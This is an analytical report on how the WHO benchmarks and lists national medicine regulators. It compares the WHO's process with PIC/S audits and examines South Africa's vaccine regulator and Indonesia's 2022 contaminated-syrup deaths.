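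The evaluation covered only vaccines, and South Africa had good reason to start with them. Global buyers such as Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries, require WHO prequalification, and level 3 let companies in South Africa start applying for it, according to Devex's *What South Africa's new vaccine regulatory status means*. The country's vaccine industry was small but growing, and Cape Town had a WHO-backed centre for mRNA vaccine technology.

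The WHO publishes the levels of regulators that reach 3 or 4, but it shares the detailed scores only if the country agrees. SAHPRA's public statements give only levels, so the clearest evidence of its weaknesses comes from elsewhere. In October 2022, the month of the announcement, its chief executive, Boitumelo Semete-Makokotlela, told parliament that SAHPRA was "severely understaffed" in monitoring side effects. It had five people for this work, while the British regulator had about 60 for a comparable number of reports. Overall, SAHPRA had filled 265 of its 375 posts in 2021/22. Spotlight found that 1,236 of the 2,428 applications for generic medicines since 2018 had waited longer than SAHPRA's target of 250 working days.

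The WHO's verdict didn't cover generics, so the delays with them don't contradict it. The five-person team is harder to explain, since the vaccine evaluation includes side effects. The immunisation programme may have done part of the work, which the GBT allows, or staffing may have been one of the few items a regulator can leave unfinished at level 3. Either way, the WHO can rate a system "stable, well-functioning" even if it has very few staff.

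SAHPRA isn't unusual in this. Owusu-Asante, Salek and colleagues (2026) compared six African regulators, including SAHPRA, that have level 3 for medicines, vaccines or both, and concluded that they had too few staff to carry out their mandates fully. Officials of all six regulators co-wrote the study. They know their own staffing, but they would also benefit from larger budgets. The study also reports that new applications in South Africa wait about a year before assessment starts.

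SAHPRA's known plans address some of these problems. At the end of 2022 it said it would recruit more people and that only 25 posts still lacked funding. According to Healthy DEvelopments, a German government website on health projects abroad, SAHPRA is also replacing a largely manual system of spreadsheets and separate processes with an integrated digital one, which should help it reach level 4.

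Another gap is in checking medicines already on sale. SAHPRA has no testing laboratory of its own and uses a WHO-prequalified one at North-West University. Andy Gray, a pharmaceutical scientist who sits on three of SAHPRA's advisory committees, wrote in *Inside The Box with Dr Andy Gray* (2026) that SAHPRA needs to do more to collect samples proactively from every stage of distribution. GBT assessments commonly find that other countries also need stronger market surveillance, according to the National Department of Health's *Ministers talking points for Launch of the SA National Action Plan* (2025).

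Gray quotes a GBT item that requires a law authorising the regulator to take samples at different points in the supply chain. A country can meet that item without taking many samples, so other items have to establish whether the regulator uses this power.

The WHO normally re-benchmarks a recognised regulator every three to seven years, and it re-benchmarked South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, after about four. The WHO confirmed level 3 for vaccines as of 18 August 2026, according to SAHPRA's *South Africa Maintains WHO Maturity Level 3 (ML3) for Vaccine Regulation* (2026), and SAHPRA is now aiming for level 4. The recognition still covers only vaccines. In August 2025 SAHPRA had not yet reached level 3 for medicines.

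### What PIC/S and the WHO each examine in South Africa

SAHPRA also belongs to PIC/S, whose audit is narrower in one way and broader in another.

| | PIC/S | WHO benchmarking |
|---|---|---|
| Work it examines | GMP inspection, and the laws, laboratories and alert systems behind it | The national system and eight functions, including inspection |
| Products covered in South Africa | Medicines generally | Vaccines |
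| Product approval, clinical trials and monitoring of side effects | Outside its scope | Included |
| Observed inspections | Part of the audit | Normally omitted for active PIC/S members |
| Form of the result | Membership | A level for each function and overall |
| Latest known position | Reassessment still without a visit date at the end of 2023 | Level 3 confirmed in August 2026 |

A foreign regulator that wants to import South African tablets would learn more from South Africa's PIC/S membership than from its WHO level, because PIC/S has at least audited the inspectorate that visits the tablet factory. Neither covers SAHPRA's approval of the tablets. But for a South African vaccine, the WHO's evaluation covers the approval, the factory inspection and the release of each batch.

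The two systems are also less independent than they look. For active PIC/S members, the WHO normally relies on PIC/S's assessment of the inspectors instead of observing inspections itself. If it did so in South Africa in 2022, its verdict on the inspection function may have depended partly on much older observations of inspectors at work, because PIC/S had been postponing its own reassessment of South Africa since 2019.

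### Competence is mostly inferred

Assessors use the GBT to examine what a regulator has (laws, an organisational structure, money and staff), what it does (its procedures) and what it produces (such as decisions and reports). They can check most of this through documents and interviews. The tool requires staff to be competent, but according to WHO, it generally doesn't define the competencies or assess them directly. Assessors infer them from the regulator's output.

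How much an assessor can learn from a regulator's work depends on the type of document. An assessor who reads a scientific review of a vaccine can often tell whether the reviewer understood the trial, because the review includes both the data and the reasoning. The assessor can learn less from an inspection report, because it contains only what the inspectors noticed.

The WHO has two optional exercises that give more direct evidence. In an observed audit, assessors accompany the regulator's inspectors to a factory, usually a few weeks or months before the formal visit, and judge their competence, attitudes and methods. In a vigilance field visit, assessors examine how the system for reporting side effects works in practice. They use the findings from both when scoring the relevant sub-indicators.

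An observed audit could change a regulator's result considerably. If inspectors walked past an obvious source of contamination, the assessors would have reason to lower the scores that depend on competent inspection, even if the regulator had an approved inspection procedure, complete training records and punctual reports. A few lower scores would be enough to deny a function level 3, which requires nearly all its items to be complete. The audit has the same limits as PIC/S's observed inspections, but it is still much better than no observation, especially for regulators outside PIC/S, whose inspectors may never have worked in front of foreign colleagues.

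### How reliable are the scores?

Under the WHO's procedure, assessors discuss doubtful scores every evening, settle their differences and give the regulator "one consistent message". For complicated systems the WHO may assign two assessors to each function, but they also discuss their scores with each other. The agreed score therefore doesn't show whether the assessors all reached it independently or one of them persuaded the others. To measure reliability, two teams would have to score the same regulator separately and compare their results item by item.

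Reliable scoring matters more under the WHO's rule than it would with an average, because a single wrong score can change the level. Suppose a regulator deserves full marks on all 38 items that the national system needs for level 3, and assessors have a 1% chance of wrongly marking each one "not implemented". The chance of at least one such mistake, which would deny the regulator level 3, is 1 − 0.99^38, or about 32%.

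The WHO's procedure is well suited to catching such mistakes. The regulator hears its scores during the visit, can dispute them, and can later send more documents or appeal. The WHO also acknowledges in its manual that some sub-indicators "may not be sensitive enough" to give an accurate finding. But a regulator has no reason to challenge a score that is too generous, and the assessors have to seek consensus with the staff they are scoring. The corrections therefore probably raise scores more often than they lower them.

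In 2026 the WHO began sending its recommendations on levels 3 and 4 to independent experts, who advise on whether the findings support them. Mozambique was among the first countries to reach level 3 through this process, and South Africa's renewal also went through it, according to WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026). The experts could catch some generous scores that have little evidence behind them, but they review the WHO's findings, so they are less likely to discover a weakness that the assessors never recorded.

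## How a regulator becomes a WHO Listed Authority

A WHO Listed Authority (WLA) is a regulator that the WHO has evaluated and publicly listed for stated functions and products. Besides benchmarking, the regulator must pass a performance evaluation, in which the WHO examines its decisions, reports and other output to see whether they are consistently good. By December 2025 the list contained 41 authorities from 39 countries.

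### Who can apply

Listing is voluntary, and the country concerned has to request it, according to WHO's revised policy on listed authorities. A regional body can apply on behalf of several regulators that work under common rules.

An applicant must have reached maturity level 3 overall and must meet the relevant level 4 indicators of the GBT for each function and product category in its request. A vaccine regulator at level 4 in inspection and laboratory testing and level 3 in everything else can apply for those two functions. A regulator at level 2 in one function can't apply for anything, even if it is at level 4 in all the others, because its lowest function sets its overall level. South Africa's regulator, which has level 3 for vaccines and scored level 4 for lot release in 2022, seems to meet the benchmark conditions for a listing in lot release alone.

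The regulator also needs a track record of doing the work itself. It may rely selectively on other regulators, for instance by using their reports on factories abroad, but it can't be listed for approving medicines if it only copies other countries' approvals. As an exception, the policy counts a regulator as performing a function if it has legally delegated that function to another country's regulator.

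### From the plan to the decision

Once the WHO has confirmed that a regulator is eligible, the two agree on a written plan for the evaluation and commit people and money to it. The evaluation's length depends on how many functions and products the regulator wants to cover, how complete its documents are and how ready it is. RAPS reported that, under an earlier draft of the policy, the WHO would have told a candidate that was unlikely to qualify within 6 to 12 months to reapply later. If the WHO works this way in practice, weak candidates will usually drop out before they can fail the evaluation, much as PIC/S delays weak applicants instead of rejecting them.

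Under the policy, the WHO takes account of earlier benchmarking and audits, both its own and those of organisations it recognises, and adjusts the depth of the new evaluation accordingly. When the evaluation is finished, an advisory group reviews the findings.

The group advises whether the evaluation's findings support the WHO's recommendation to list or delist a regulator. Under its terms of reference (WHO, 2022), it had 15 members, whom the WHO chose after an open call. Members serve in a personal capacity for three years, are unpaid apart from travel costs and must declare their interests. They normally decide by consensus, in closed session, and record any minority opinion in their report. The group now has 20 members from all six WHO regions and also advises on maturity levels 3 and 4, according to the WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on Regulatory Systems Strengthening (TAG-RSS)*.

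These rules give some protection against a careless or politically convenient listing, but the group depends heavily on the WHO. The WHO appoints the members and can dismiss them at any time if the WHO's interests require it. The WHO's Regulation and Safety Unit serves as the group's secretariat and presents the evaluation findings to it. The WHO doesn't have to follow the group's advice, and it decides whether to publish the group's reports. In PIC/S, by contrast, any member can block an admission.

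The WHO is more open than PIC/S about the result. It publishes the functions and products covered, the evidence reviewed, the process followed and the period of validity, and its list links to a summary for each listing. Non-public information from the regulator stays confidential, so an outsider can learn what kind of evidence the WHO used but can't repeat the evaluation.

### How the WHO tests inspections

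Under the policy, the WHO examines a regulator's key outputs and checks that it has followed international standards consistently over time. These standards include PIC/S guidelines, so an inspectorate may face much the same expectations in both systems. The policy doesn't set a minimum number of reports or years for "consistent". It leaves such details to separate guidance, chiefly the WHO's 272-page *Manual for the performance evaluation of regulatory authorities*, which covers the functions one by one.

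The inspection function covers more than the factory inspections that a PIC/S audit examines. South Korea's first listing, for example, covered inspections for good storage and distribution practice as well as GMP (WHO, 2023). The function's outputs include inspection reports, verdicts on factories, certificates and decisions about whether a company has corrected its faults.

Evaluators can use a series of inspection reports to see whether different inspectors grade the same fault alike, whether verdicts match findings and whether anyone checked the corrections. As in a PIC/S audit, a random sample of reports would probably reveal any common flaw of this kind, but finding none is much less reassuring if the inspectorate picks the reports.

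However, consistent work can still be wrong. If an inspectorate has never taught its staff to check where a factory buys its ingredients, its reports may agree with one another year after year, but they will all omit the same danger. An evaluator could spot the omission by comparing the reports with the PIC/S guide, but only if the inspectors recorded which areas they checked.

WHO's benchmarking manual includes observed audits as one way to measure performance, but the shortened evaluation for former SRAs omits them. WHO may therefore have listed a former SRA for inspection without seeing any of its inspectors at work, although many of these inspectorates have been through PIC/S or EU audits.

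### The standard and shorter routes

The WHO has a standard route to listing and two shorter ones, called abridged and streamlined. The choice depends on how much evidence about a regulator already exists, according to *WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework*, a 2024 study by WHO staff. In practice, former stringent regulatory authorities (SRAs) have taken a different route from newcomers. In June 2025, the WHO described all the SRAs as moving to the new list through an "abbreviated performance evaluation" (WHO, 2025).

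The advisory group considered candidates for both the abridged and standard routes on the same morning in April 2024. WHO's *Draft Agenda* (2024) listed the American FDA under the abridged route and Singapore's Health Sciences Authority under the standard one.

| | FDA | Singapore's Health Sciences Authority |
|---|---|---|
| SRA status | Yes | No |
| Basis for its place on the transitional list | SRA status and other earlier recognition, but no WHO benchmark | WHO benchmark |
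| Route in April 2024 | Abridged | Standard |
| First listing | May 2024 | October 2023, for some functions |
| Next step | – | More functions in May 2024 |

Singapore had to prove itself with the WHO's own tools. In October 2023 the WHO listed it for only some functions. The WHO added others, including market surveillance, after the April meeting, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Expands List of Trusted Regulatory Agencies to 36*. The FDA, by contrast, could draw on evidence that other bodies had collected for other purposes. The policy does not exempt former SRAs from maturity level 3, but it lets the WHO use existing evidence, and the WHO probably relied heavily on such evidence when it assessed the FDA.

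The agenda also left the advisory group little time to discuss each regulator, though its members only had to check that the findings supported the recommendation and may have read the evaluation reports beforehand. It allowed three hours for the presentations on the FDA and Singapore and half an hour to discuss them. The day before, a European network of 30 national regulators had received an hour and a half of presentation and an hour of discussion, or about two minutes of discussion for each country.

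### The listings so far

Citeline's *First Three Medicine Regulators Gain 'WHO-Listed Authority' Status* reported that the regulators of Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland were the first to be listed. The largest group followed in May 2024, when the WHO added the FDA and the European Medicines Regulatory Network. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, the network consists of the European Commission, the European Medicines Agency and the regulators of 30 countries.

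| Date | New listings | Total authorities | Total countries | Countries that had SRA status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| May 2024 | United States, European network | 36 | 34 | 32 |
| August 2025 | Canada, Japan, United Kingdom | 39 | 37 | 35 |
| December 2025 | Australia, Indonesia | 41 | 39 | 36 |

Australia's listing ended the SRA transition, because every former SRA was now on the new list. In its announcement, WHO (2025) described the network as having "a broader and more inclusive geography". The list covered the 36 countries that already had SRA status and added three more, all in Asia. It still contained no regulator from Africa or Latin America.

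Indonesia's regulator was the first from a middle-income country to be listed on its own rather than as part of a regional network. The WHO praised its long-term investment, particularly in vaccine oversight. The listing came three years after contaminated syrups killed children in Indonesia, but the WHO had put Indonesia on its transitional list only for vaccines, not for medicines such as syrups.

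The WHO doesn't seem to have listed any more regulators of medicines or vaccines in the first half of 2026. In August the list on its website was still dated 22 December 2025. That leaves 17 of the 56 countries on the transitional list without a full listing, including Brazil, China, Egypt, Ghana, India, Nigeria and Russia. Rogério Gaspar, the WHO's director of regulation and prequalification, told Devex in 2022 that the transitional authorities had until 31 March 2027 to complete the evaluation. Several other regulators had formally expressed interest by December 2025, but it's unlikely that most of the 17 will finish in time.

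By the end of 2025, all 36 SRA countries had made the transition, compared with 3 of the 20 others, so the new list excluded nearly the same countries as the old one. The newcomers' slow start doesn't prove that the WHO treats them unfairly. They had a longer evaluation to complete, several had benchmarks for only one product category, and some may not have wanted a listing enough to pay for the work.

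### Does the old presumption survive?

Under WHO policy, the shorter routes use existing evidence to save limited resources and spare regulators unnecessary work. According to the WHO staff study, the transitional arrangements as a whole were also meant to protect the global supply of medicines and to recognise what regulators had already achieved. If the WHO had suspended trust in the FDA and the European Medicines Agency until it had fully evaluated them, buyers for poorer countries would have lost their main way of choosing medicines.

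A good statistical argument also supports testing some candidates less. Suppose that 20 of every 100 newcomers are weak and that the full evaluation stops 80% of the weak ones. Four weak regulators then pass along with the 80 good ones, so about 5% of those listed are weak. If only 2 of every 100 former SRAs are weak and the short evaluation stops just 40% of the weak ones, about 1% of those listed are weak, a smaller share than among the newcomers despite the easier test.

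The argument depends on the figure of 2%, though. If 20 of every 100 former SRAs were weak, 12 would get through the short evaluation, and 13% of those listed would be weak. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that the WHO can safely shorten an evaluation only if it has evidence that the regulator is probably good. SRA status by itself doesn't provide this evidence.

The long record of prequalified medicines provides such evidence for the FDA and several European agencies, but much less for the smallest members of the European network. The policy allows the WHO to treat a regional system with common laws as a single entity and also to list each of its members. This makes sense for products that the European Medicines Agency assesses for the whole EU. But national inspectors carry out factory inspections, so the evaluation would need to show that the weakest inspectorate in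 the network is good enough. EU audits are supposed to establish this, so the WHO is partly relying on them.

The old presumption therefore survives in a weaker form. Each former SRA has now gone through some evaluation, alone or as part of the European network. But none is publicly known to have failed, and strong regulators would pass a short evaluation whether or not it could detect a weak one. The WHO could check by putting a few randomly chosen former SRAs through the standard route. If they passed easily, the WHO would have much better grounds for shortening the evaluation of the rest.

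### Starting again with medical devices

The same question has come up for medical devices. The WHO's transitional list for devices, dated 1 July 2026, has 12 entries: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European network, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Five of the 12 never had SRA status for medicines.

None of the 12 regulators on the list for devices has yet passed a WLA performance evaluation in that area. Membership of a harmonisation body counts towards inclusion. All 12 have the same broad scope, devices including in-vitro diagnostics, which the WHO will define more precisely when it evaluates them. According to WHO (2026), the list will be valid for five years from when the WHO publishes guidance on that evaluation.

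This is a reasonable way to begin, as the WHO needs some list while it builds a better one. But others have already overstated what the list shows. Eglovitch (2026), in *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*, wrote that the transitional system recognises bodies that have "demonstrated effective oversight". Anvisa's *The World Health Organization publishes list containing regulatory authorities for medical devices* (2026) likewise presents the Brazilian regulator as one of 12 recognised for their capacity to supervise devices, though it later explains that the list is a preparatory step. A purchasing officer who reads only the headlines could easily mistake a regulator that is waiting for evaluation for one that has passed it.

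### Using the list

Each regulator or buyer is responsible for how it uses the list, so it has to work out whether a listing applies to the product in question. On the device list, the WHO adds that it accepts no liability for any resulting damage.

A regulator can be listed for some functions and not others, so treating it as simply "listed" can mislead. South Korea's listing for medicines in October 2023 covered monitoring side effects, market surveillance, licensing companies, inspection, laboratory testing and oversight of clinical trials, but not product approval. In 2024, a foreign regulator could therefore cite the listing as a reason to accept a South Korean inspection of a tablet factory, but not South Korea's approval of the tablets. By August 2025 the WHO had extended the listing to all functions, according to PAHO.

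The WHO also divides medicines into types, such as generics, new chemical medicines and biological ones. Its December 2025 list runs to 21 pages (WHO, 2025), whereas the SRA definition had three short conditions. In the interview study, someone at a UN agency that buys medicines said it was a challenge to keep track of which regulators are listed for what. Other interviewees thought the detail was necessary, because a small agency can't do everything equally well. A searchable database would solve much of the buyer's problem without losing the detail, because the buyer could enter a product and a function and see which regulators qualify.

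### What insiders told the WHO

The interview study gives the fullest published account of how people involved in the framework see it. Between September 2023 and April 2024, one interviewer spoke by video to 27 people from 14 organisations. They included WHO officials, regulators and representatives of donors, drug companies and international buyers. Most welcomed the new framework, and one WHO official called it "transformative".

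The study is not independent of the WHO, which paid for it and employs its authors in the department that runs the scheme. They include Gaspar, who heads the department, and Hiiti Sillo, who heads the unit that carries out the evaluations. The WHO or the participants' own organisations chose whom to interview. Some of the regulators were under evaluation at the time, so they had a reason to be polite to the WHO. The authors concealed names during transcription, which hid participants' identities from readers but not necessarily from the interviewer. The praise is therefore weak evidence, but the complaints deserve more weight because both the participants and the authors had little to gain from airing them.

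Regulators' most concrete complaint was about the workload. One called the evaluation "a very heavy process", but said they understood why. Regulators set up task forces, sometimes with outside experts, and had to collect evidence from many departments while doing their normal work. Some found the indicators hard to interpret, and others faced national secrecy laws that conflicted with the WHO's demand for openness. The WHO had already simplified the evaluation in response to public comments and trials in three countries.

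The burden of evaluation affects which regulators get listed. Regulators in the study that had completed the evaluation or were going through it largely funded it themselves. A regulator in a poor country may do good inspections but be unable to spare a dozen people to document them. In that case, its absence from the list reflects its budget more than the quality of its inspectors. The study recommends more financial and technical support for such countries, which would help as long as the people giving the support don't also do the evaluating.

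Participants also confused listing with maturity levels. Even an official in a WHO regional office said it was not clear how levels 3 and 4 differed from a listing. A regulator can reach level 4 without ever having had a performance evaluation, and one at level 3 overall can be listed for the functions in which it meets the level 4 indicators. The numbering makes the confusion easy, because level 4 looks like the top of the scale. An official at headquarters insisted that the GBT was for building capacity and was never designed to guide purchasing.

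But the WHO has helped to create the confusion. A maturity level alone could put a regulator on the transitional list, and it can now speed up the prequalification of products the regulator has approved. A buyer could understandably conclude that a maturity level is meant to guide reliance.

An official at WHO headquarters complained that politicians and manufacturers who want to build up local production often apply "a lot of pressure" to have their national regulator listed. A listing can open export markets, so the local industry benefits whether or not the regulator has improved. After Indonesia's listing, a country director of the Asian Development Bank said it had significantly strengthened the regulator's credibility around the world, according to ANTARA (2026).

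No public evidence shows that pressure has changed a result, and the small number of newcomers suggests that the WHO hasn't given in easily. The advisory group makes it harder for a government to obtain a listing that the evidence plainly doesn't support. But governments influence the WHO through its governing bodies and its budget, which makes it hard for an official to resist them for years. Publishing the advisory group's reports would help, because the WHO would then have to explain any decision that went against the group's advice.

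### Renewal and removal

A first listing is valid for five years unless the WHO extends it. The first three listings therefore run until October 2028, and those of the FDA and the European network until May 2029. The WHO then uses a "risk-based" process to decide whether to renew a listing, so regulators that cause little concern can probably expect a lighter review.

After its first renewal, a listing has no expiry date. The WHO monitors the regulator continuously and re-evaluates it if something happens that could mean it no longer meets the requirements. The re-evaluation focuses on that concern. If the WHO concludes, after discussions with the regulator and the advisory group, that the basis for the listing is no longer valid, it can remove the regulator from the list and must publish its reasons.

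No regulator appears to have been removed so far. The additions the WHO has announced (3 + 33 + 3 + 2) add up to the 41 regulators listed at the end of 2025, so none had been removed by then, and the same list was still in use in August 2026. But the oldest listing is only three years old, so this is weak evidence about whether the WHO would remove a regulator that deserved it.

Removing a regulator from the list would certainly be a hard decision. Buyers may have contracts for medicines that the regulator approved, and removal could interrupt their supply. The government concerned would also object. Because the WHO lists regulators by function, it could presumably take the milder step of withdrawing only one listing, such as the one for inspection.

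Continuous monitoring lets the WHO act as soon as it learns of a problem, whereas fixed reviews in PIC/S have sometimes come years late. But some problems are hard to detect. A regulator that loses its chief inspector or merges with another agency will attract attention. If its inspectors become less thorough, however, their reports may look the same as before, and the WHO might not find out until a group of patients has been poisoned.

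## Indonesia: syrup deaths under an inspectorate PIC/S had admitted

In 2022 more than 200 Indonesian children died of acute kidney injury linked to medicinal syrups containing ethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used in antifreeze and brake fluid. About 120 others survived, some with disabilities, according to Reuters' *Indonesia court finds drugmakers at fault over toxic cough syrup, awards parents* (2024). Indonesia's regulator, the Indonesian Food and Drug Authority (BPOM), had by then belonged to PIC/S for ten years. In December 2025 the WHO listed BPOM as a trusted regulator, but only for vaccines.

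### From admission to the courts

BPOM applied to PIC/S in April 2008, and auditors visited in November 2010. They returned in December 2011, mainly because of problems with traditional herbal medicines. After BPOM made further corrections, the auditors recommended admission, and the agency became the 41st member on 1 July 2012. *Keputusan Presiden Republik Indonesia Nomor 35 Tahun 2012* (2012), the presidential decree on membership, justified stronger drug oversight as a way to provide safe, effective medicines and make the Indonesian drug industry more competitive.

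By 24 October 2022 the health ministry had counted 255 cases of kidney injury and 143 deaths, according to Dianti and Ekawati's *Indonesians agonize over child deaths blamed on cough syrups*. The government banned the sale and prescription of all syrups, then lifted the ban for those it considered safe. BPOM named contaminated products on 20 and 30 October. On 2 November the WHO issued an alert about eight of them, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indonesia* (2022). The alert also covered diethylene glycol, a related and similarly toxic solvent.

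BPOM inspected companies, tried to trace the raw materials and revoked the licences of two ingredient suppliers, Taylor (2022) reported in *Asia-Pacific Roundup*. It also worked with the police on a case against two drug companies, according to *Health Minister Reveals Contaminated Medicine as Cause of Acute Kidney Injury* (Cabinet Secretariat of the Republic of Indonesia).

The criminal case against the drugmaker Afi Farma gives the fullest public account of the cause. In November 2023 a court convicted the company's head and three other officials and sentenced each to two years in prison and a fine of 1 billion rupiah (about $63,000), according to Daily Mirror's *Boss of Indonesia cough syrup maker jailed after child deaths*. Another court had already given ten-year sentences to four people from the companies that sold the fake ingredient. Afi Farma's lawyer said the company had not knowingly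 supplied deadly ingredients and had appealed.

More than 20 families also sued BPOM, the health ministry and several companies. In August 2024 a Jakarta court ordered Afi Farma and the chemical supplier CV Samudera Chemical to pay up to 60 million rupiah (about $3,850) to each family. It did not hold BPOM or the ministry liable, and neither did the administrative court in a separate case. Reuters reported that the Jakarta court's published document included no reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges thought BPOM had done its job or only that it wasn't legally liable.

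### How the solvent reached the factory

Many syrups contain propylene glycol, a harmless solvent that was in short supply worldwide in 2021. Ethylene glycol cost less than half as much, and CV Samudera, a small company that supplied soap ingredients, began selling it as propylene glycol. Reuters' *Court papers* (2023) reconstructed the rest of the events from the 373-page ruling in the Afi Farma case.

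CV Samudera downloaded the logo of Dow Chemical Thailand, a major producer of the real solvent, and put it on drums of industrial ethylene glycol. It sold the drums to a distributor until May 2022. The distributor issued certificates of analysis, which are supposed to report test results, for several batches it had not tested. The material then went to Afi Farma's supplier and from there into 70 batches of cough syrup. The head of CV Samudera said he had not known anyone would use it in medicine.

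Police later found that the ingredients contained up to 99% ethylene glycol. The WHO's limit is 0.1%.

Several safeguards could have stopped the drums or the syrup.

| Safeguard | Who was responsible | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier checks | Afi Farma and the traders | Untested material passed along the chain with certificates |
| Ingredient testing | Afi Farma | It did not test what its supplier sent |
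| Product approval | BPOM | It approved the syrup in 2021 without results for ethylene glycol |
| Factory inspection | BPOM | No inspection findings are reported from the ruling |
| Market sampling | BPOM | It had no method of testing for ethylene glycol until October 2022 |

Afi Farma's own ingredient test was the best place to catch the fraud, because a drum of solvent that is nearly all poison will fail a suitable test wherever in the drum the sample comes from. Testing a few tablets from a large batch, by contrast, can easily miss the bad ones. The worst material was about 990 times over the limit, so the test did not need to be very precise. It would also have worked however convincing the labels and certificates were.

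BPOM blamed the companies, saying that several parties in the supply chain had exploited gaps in the safety rules and that drugmakers had not checked their raw materials properly. The convictions support much of this. But BPOM also had some control over the traders, since it revoked two suppliers' licences, and one of the gaps was in its own approvals. Indonesia's pharmacopoeia, the official book of drug standards, first set a limit for ethylene glycol in its 2020 edition. Afi Farma registered its product the following year under the old edition, and BPOM approved it "thoughtlessly", in the words of the ruling.

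The problem also involved more than one manufacturer. The WHO's alert covered eight products, and the authorities were pursuing two drug companies within weeks of the first public warnings. Because safeguards at different companies failed in the same way, a regulator that had asked every syrup maker for the test results would probably have prevented some of the deaths.

### Could an audit have revealed the weakness?

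An audit might have found that BPOM was badly prepared for a fraud like the relabelled drums, though no audit in 2012 could have found the drums themselves, because the fraud began nine years later. PIC/S cut its checklist from 89 indicators to 78 at about the time BPOM joined, so auditors reassessing BPOM before the deaths would have used the current indicators.

BPOM's clearest known mistake was approving Afi Farma's syrup, but PIC/S audits don't cover product approval. The WHO does examine approvals, but the maturity level 3 it announced for BPOM in 2019 covered only vaccines. Neither assessment therefore covered how BPOM approved syrups.

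Auditors could have learned about the depth of BPOM's inspections by accompanying its inspectors to a syrup factory. Good inspectors would ask for the factory's own tests of its solvents and ask who made the solvent in each drum, not just who sold it. If the inspectors had accepted a trader's certificate instead, the auditors would have seen the weakness that mattered in 2022. However, the subject might never have come up if the few inspections they observed were at factories that make only tablets. Reuters does not report when BPOM last inspected Afi Farma or what it found there, so it's unclear whether the inspectors missed the lack of testing or had not visited recently.

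Auditors had a better chance of finding a gap at the national medicines laboratory. A BPOM official testified that the agency developed its method for analysing ethylene glycol only in October 2022, when it was already trying to explain the deaths. Yet the laboratory had held an international accreditation since 1998, and the WHO had inspected it in May 2018 and February 2019. Such accreditation and inspections mainly check that a laboratory performs its tests properly, so they can easily miss a test that it should offer but doesn't.

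An auditor could have found the gap by asking how the laboratory would detect a toxic solvent in a syrup. This was an obvious question, since BPOM's own slides, published by Japan's PMDA, list earlier poisonings in Haiti, Argentina, Bangladesh, India, Nigeria and Panama and describe the danger as "not new". The national laboratory develops methods for 34 provincial laboratories and trains their staff, so the provinces probably had no suitable method either.

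Cost and equipment don't seem to have been the main obstacle. WHO inspectors recorded in January 2023 that the laboratory used gas chromatography, the usual technique for measuring these solvents. BPOM had named contaminated products in the same month it developed its method. The inspectors also noticed that the laboratory's procedure for proficiency testing, which checks whether its results are accurate, did not mention gas chromatography. They later accepted the laboratory's corrections to its quality system.

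The missing method also undermined market surveillance. Suppose 1% of the syrup batches on sale are contaminated and a regulator samples batches at random. It has a 63% chance of picking at least one bad batch with 100 samples (1 − 0.99^100) and a 95% chance with 300. But if the laboratory doesn't test for ethylene glycol, sampling won't reveal the contamination however many batches are sampled. To notice this problem, an auditor would have had to ask how BPOM chose its tests, as well as check that it had a sampling plan and carried it out.

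A better complaint system would probably have helped less, because parents and doctors first saw children with failing kidneys and had no reason to complain about a cough syrup. Connecting the cases was a job for the system that monitors side effects, which PIC/S does not audit. Auditors could still have checked whether the inspectorate heard from hospitals about unexplained clusters of illness, although the court papers, as reported, do not show whether it did.

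### What PIC/S and the WHO did afterwards

PIC/S was due to reassess BPOM in 2020, but the pandemic delayed it. A reassessment on schedule would have come before the fraud and might have prompted BPOM to develop a test for toxic solvents, but only if the auditors had thought to ask, since the indicators don't list particular poisons.

PIC/S could still do some assessment remotely during the pandemic. In 2022 it replaced its visit to New Zealand with a document review and several video calls, according to PIC/S's *2022 Annual Report* (2023). New Zealand was an easier case because an Irish auditor had already observed one of its inspections in December 2019, but auditors could have reviewed BPOM's laboratory methods by video too.

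The deaths did not visibly speed up the reassessment. The same annual report, published seven months after BPOM's first public warning, says that PIC/S had identified three auditors for Indonesia and that the process should start in 2023. Its entry on Indonesia attributes the delay to the pandemic and doesn't mention the poisonings. PIC/S appointed the team that November and expected a visit in 2024. The PIC/S news items for 2026 don't mention the visit, but they don't report reassessments of any other members either, so the omission is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

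PIC/S may have discussed the deaths privately. An emergency audit is also not always the best response to a disaster, and this one would have taken up the time of BPOM staff who were busy tracing syrups.

Indonesia's health ministry issued three supplements to the pharmacopoeia and tightened the licensing of drug wholesalers, and BPOM introduced new rules on monitoring side effects and medicines on the market. These changes address several of the weaknesses that the poisonings exposed. A reassessment would need to check whether BPOM applies them well.

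The WHO examined BPOM twice after the deaths, first in a routine laboratory inspection in January 2023 and then in the much larger evaluation that led to the 2025 listing.

### What the 2025 listing covers

In March 2024, BPOM asked to become a WHO Listed Authority. The WHO used its shorter "streamlined" evaluation, so that route is also open to regulators outside the rich countries on the old SRA list. The WHO's *Performance Evaluation Report* gives the scope as vaccines and explains how the WHO tested BPOM's work.

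| Function | How the WHO tested it | Listed for vaccines? |
|---|---|---|
| Product approval | Review of BPOM's work on applications the WHO had chosen | Yes |
| Licensing of companies | Review of BPOM's self-assessment | Yes |
| Factory inspection | Practical test waived because BPOM belongs to PIC/S | Yes |
| Laboratory testing | Practical test waived because the WHO already uses the laboratory for vaccines | Yes |
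| Release of vaccine batches | Review of BPOM's self-assessment | Yes |
| Monitoring side effects | Field visit in August 2025 | No |
| Oversight of clinical trials | Observed inspection in August 2025 and review of applications | No |
| Market surveillance | No practical test reported | No |

One strength of the WHO's test of product approval was that the WHO chose the applications itself, so BPOM could not submit only its best work. If the WHO had also chosen applications for syrups, it might have seen whether BPOM now asks for ethylene glycol results.

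For factory inspection, by contrast, the WHO relied on PIC/S. The last publicly recorded PIC/S visit to BPOM was in December 2011, 14 years before the listing. Another was planned for 2024, and if it went ahead, the WHO had much more recent evidence. But the WHO's report mentions no such visit and records only that BPOM is a "PIC/S member".

Two of the functions missing from the list, side-effect monitoring and market surveillance, are the ones that should have detected poisoned syrup after it went on sale. The WHO sent people to Indonesia to examine side-effect monitoring, but its advisory group left that function out of its recommendation. The report doesn't explain the omission or mention the poisonings. BPOM may have fallen short, or the WHO may have needed more evidence.

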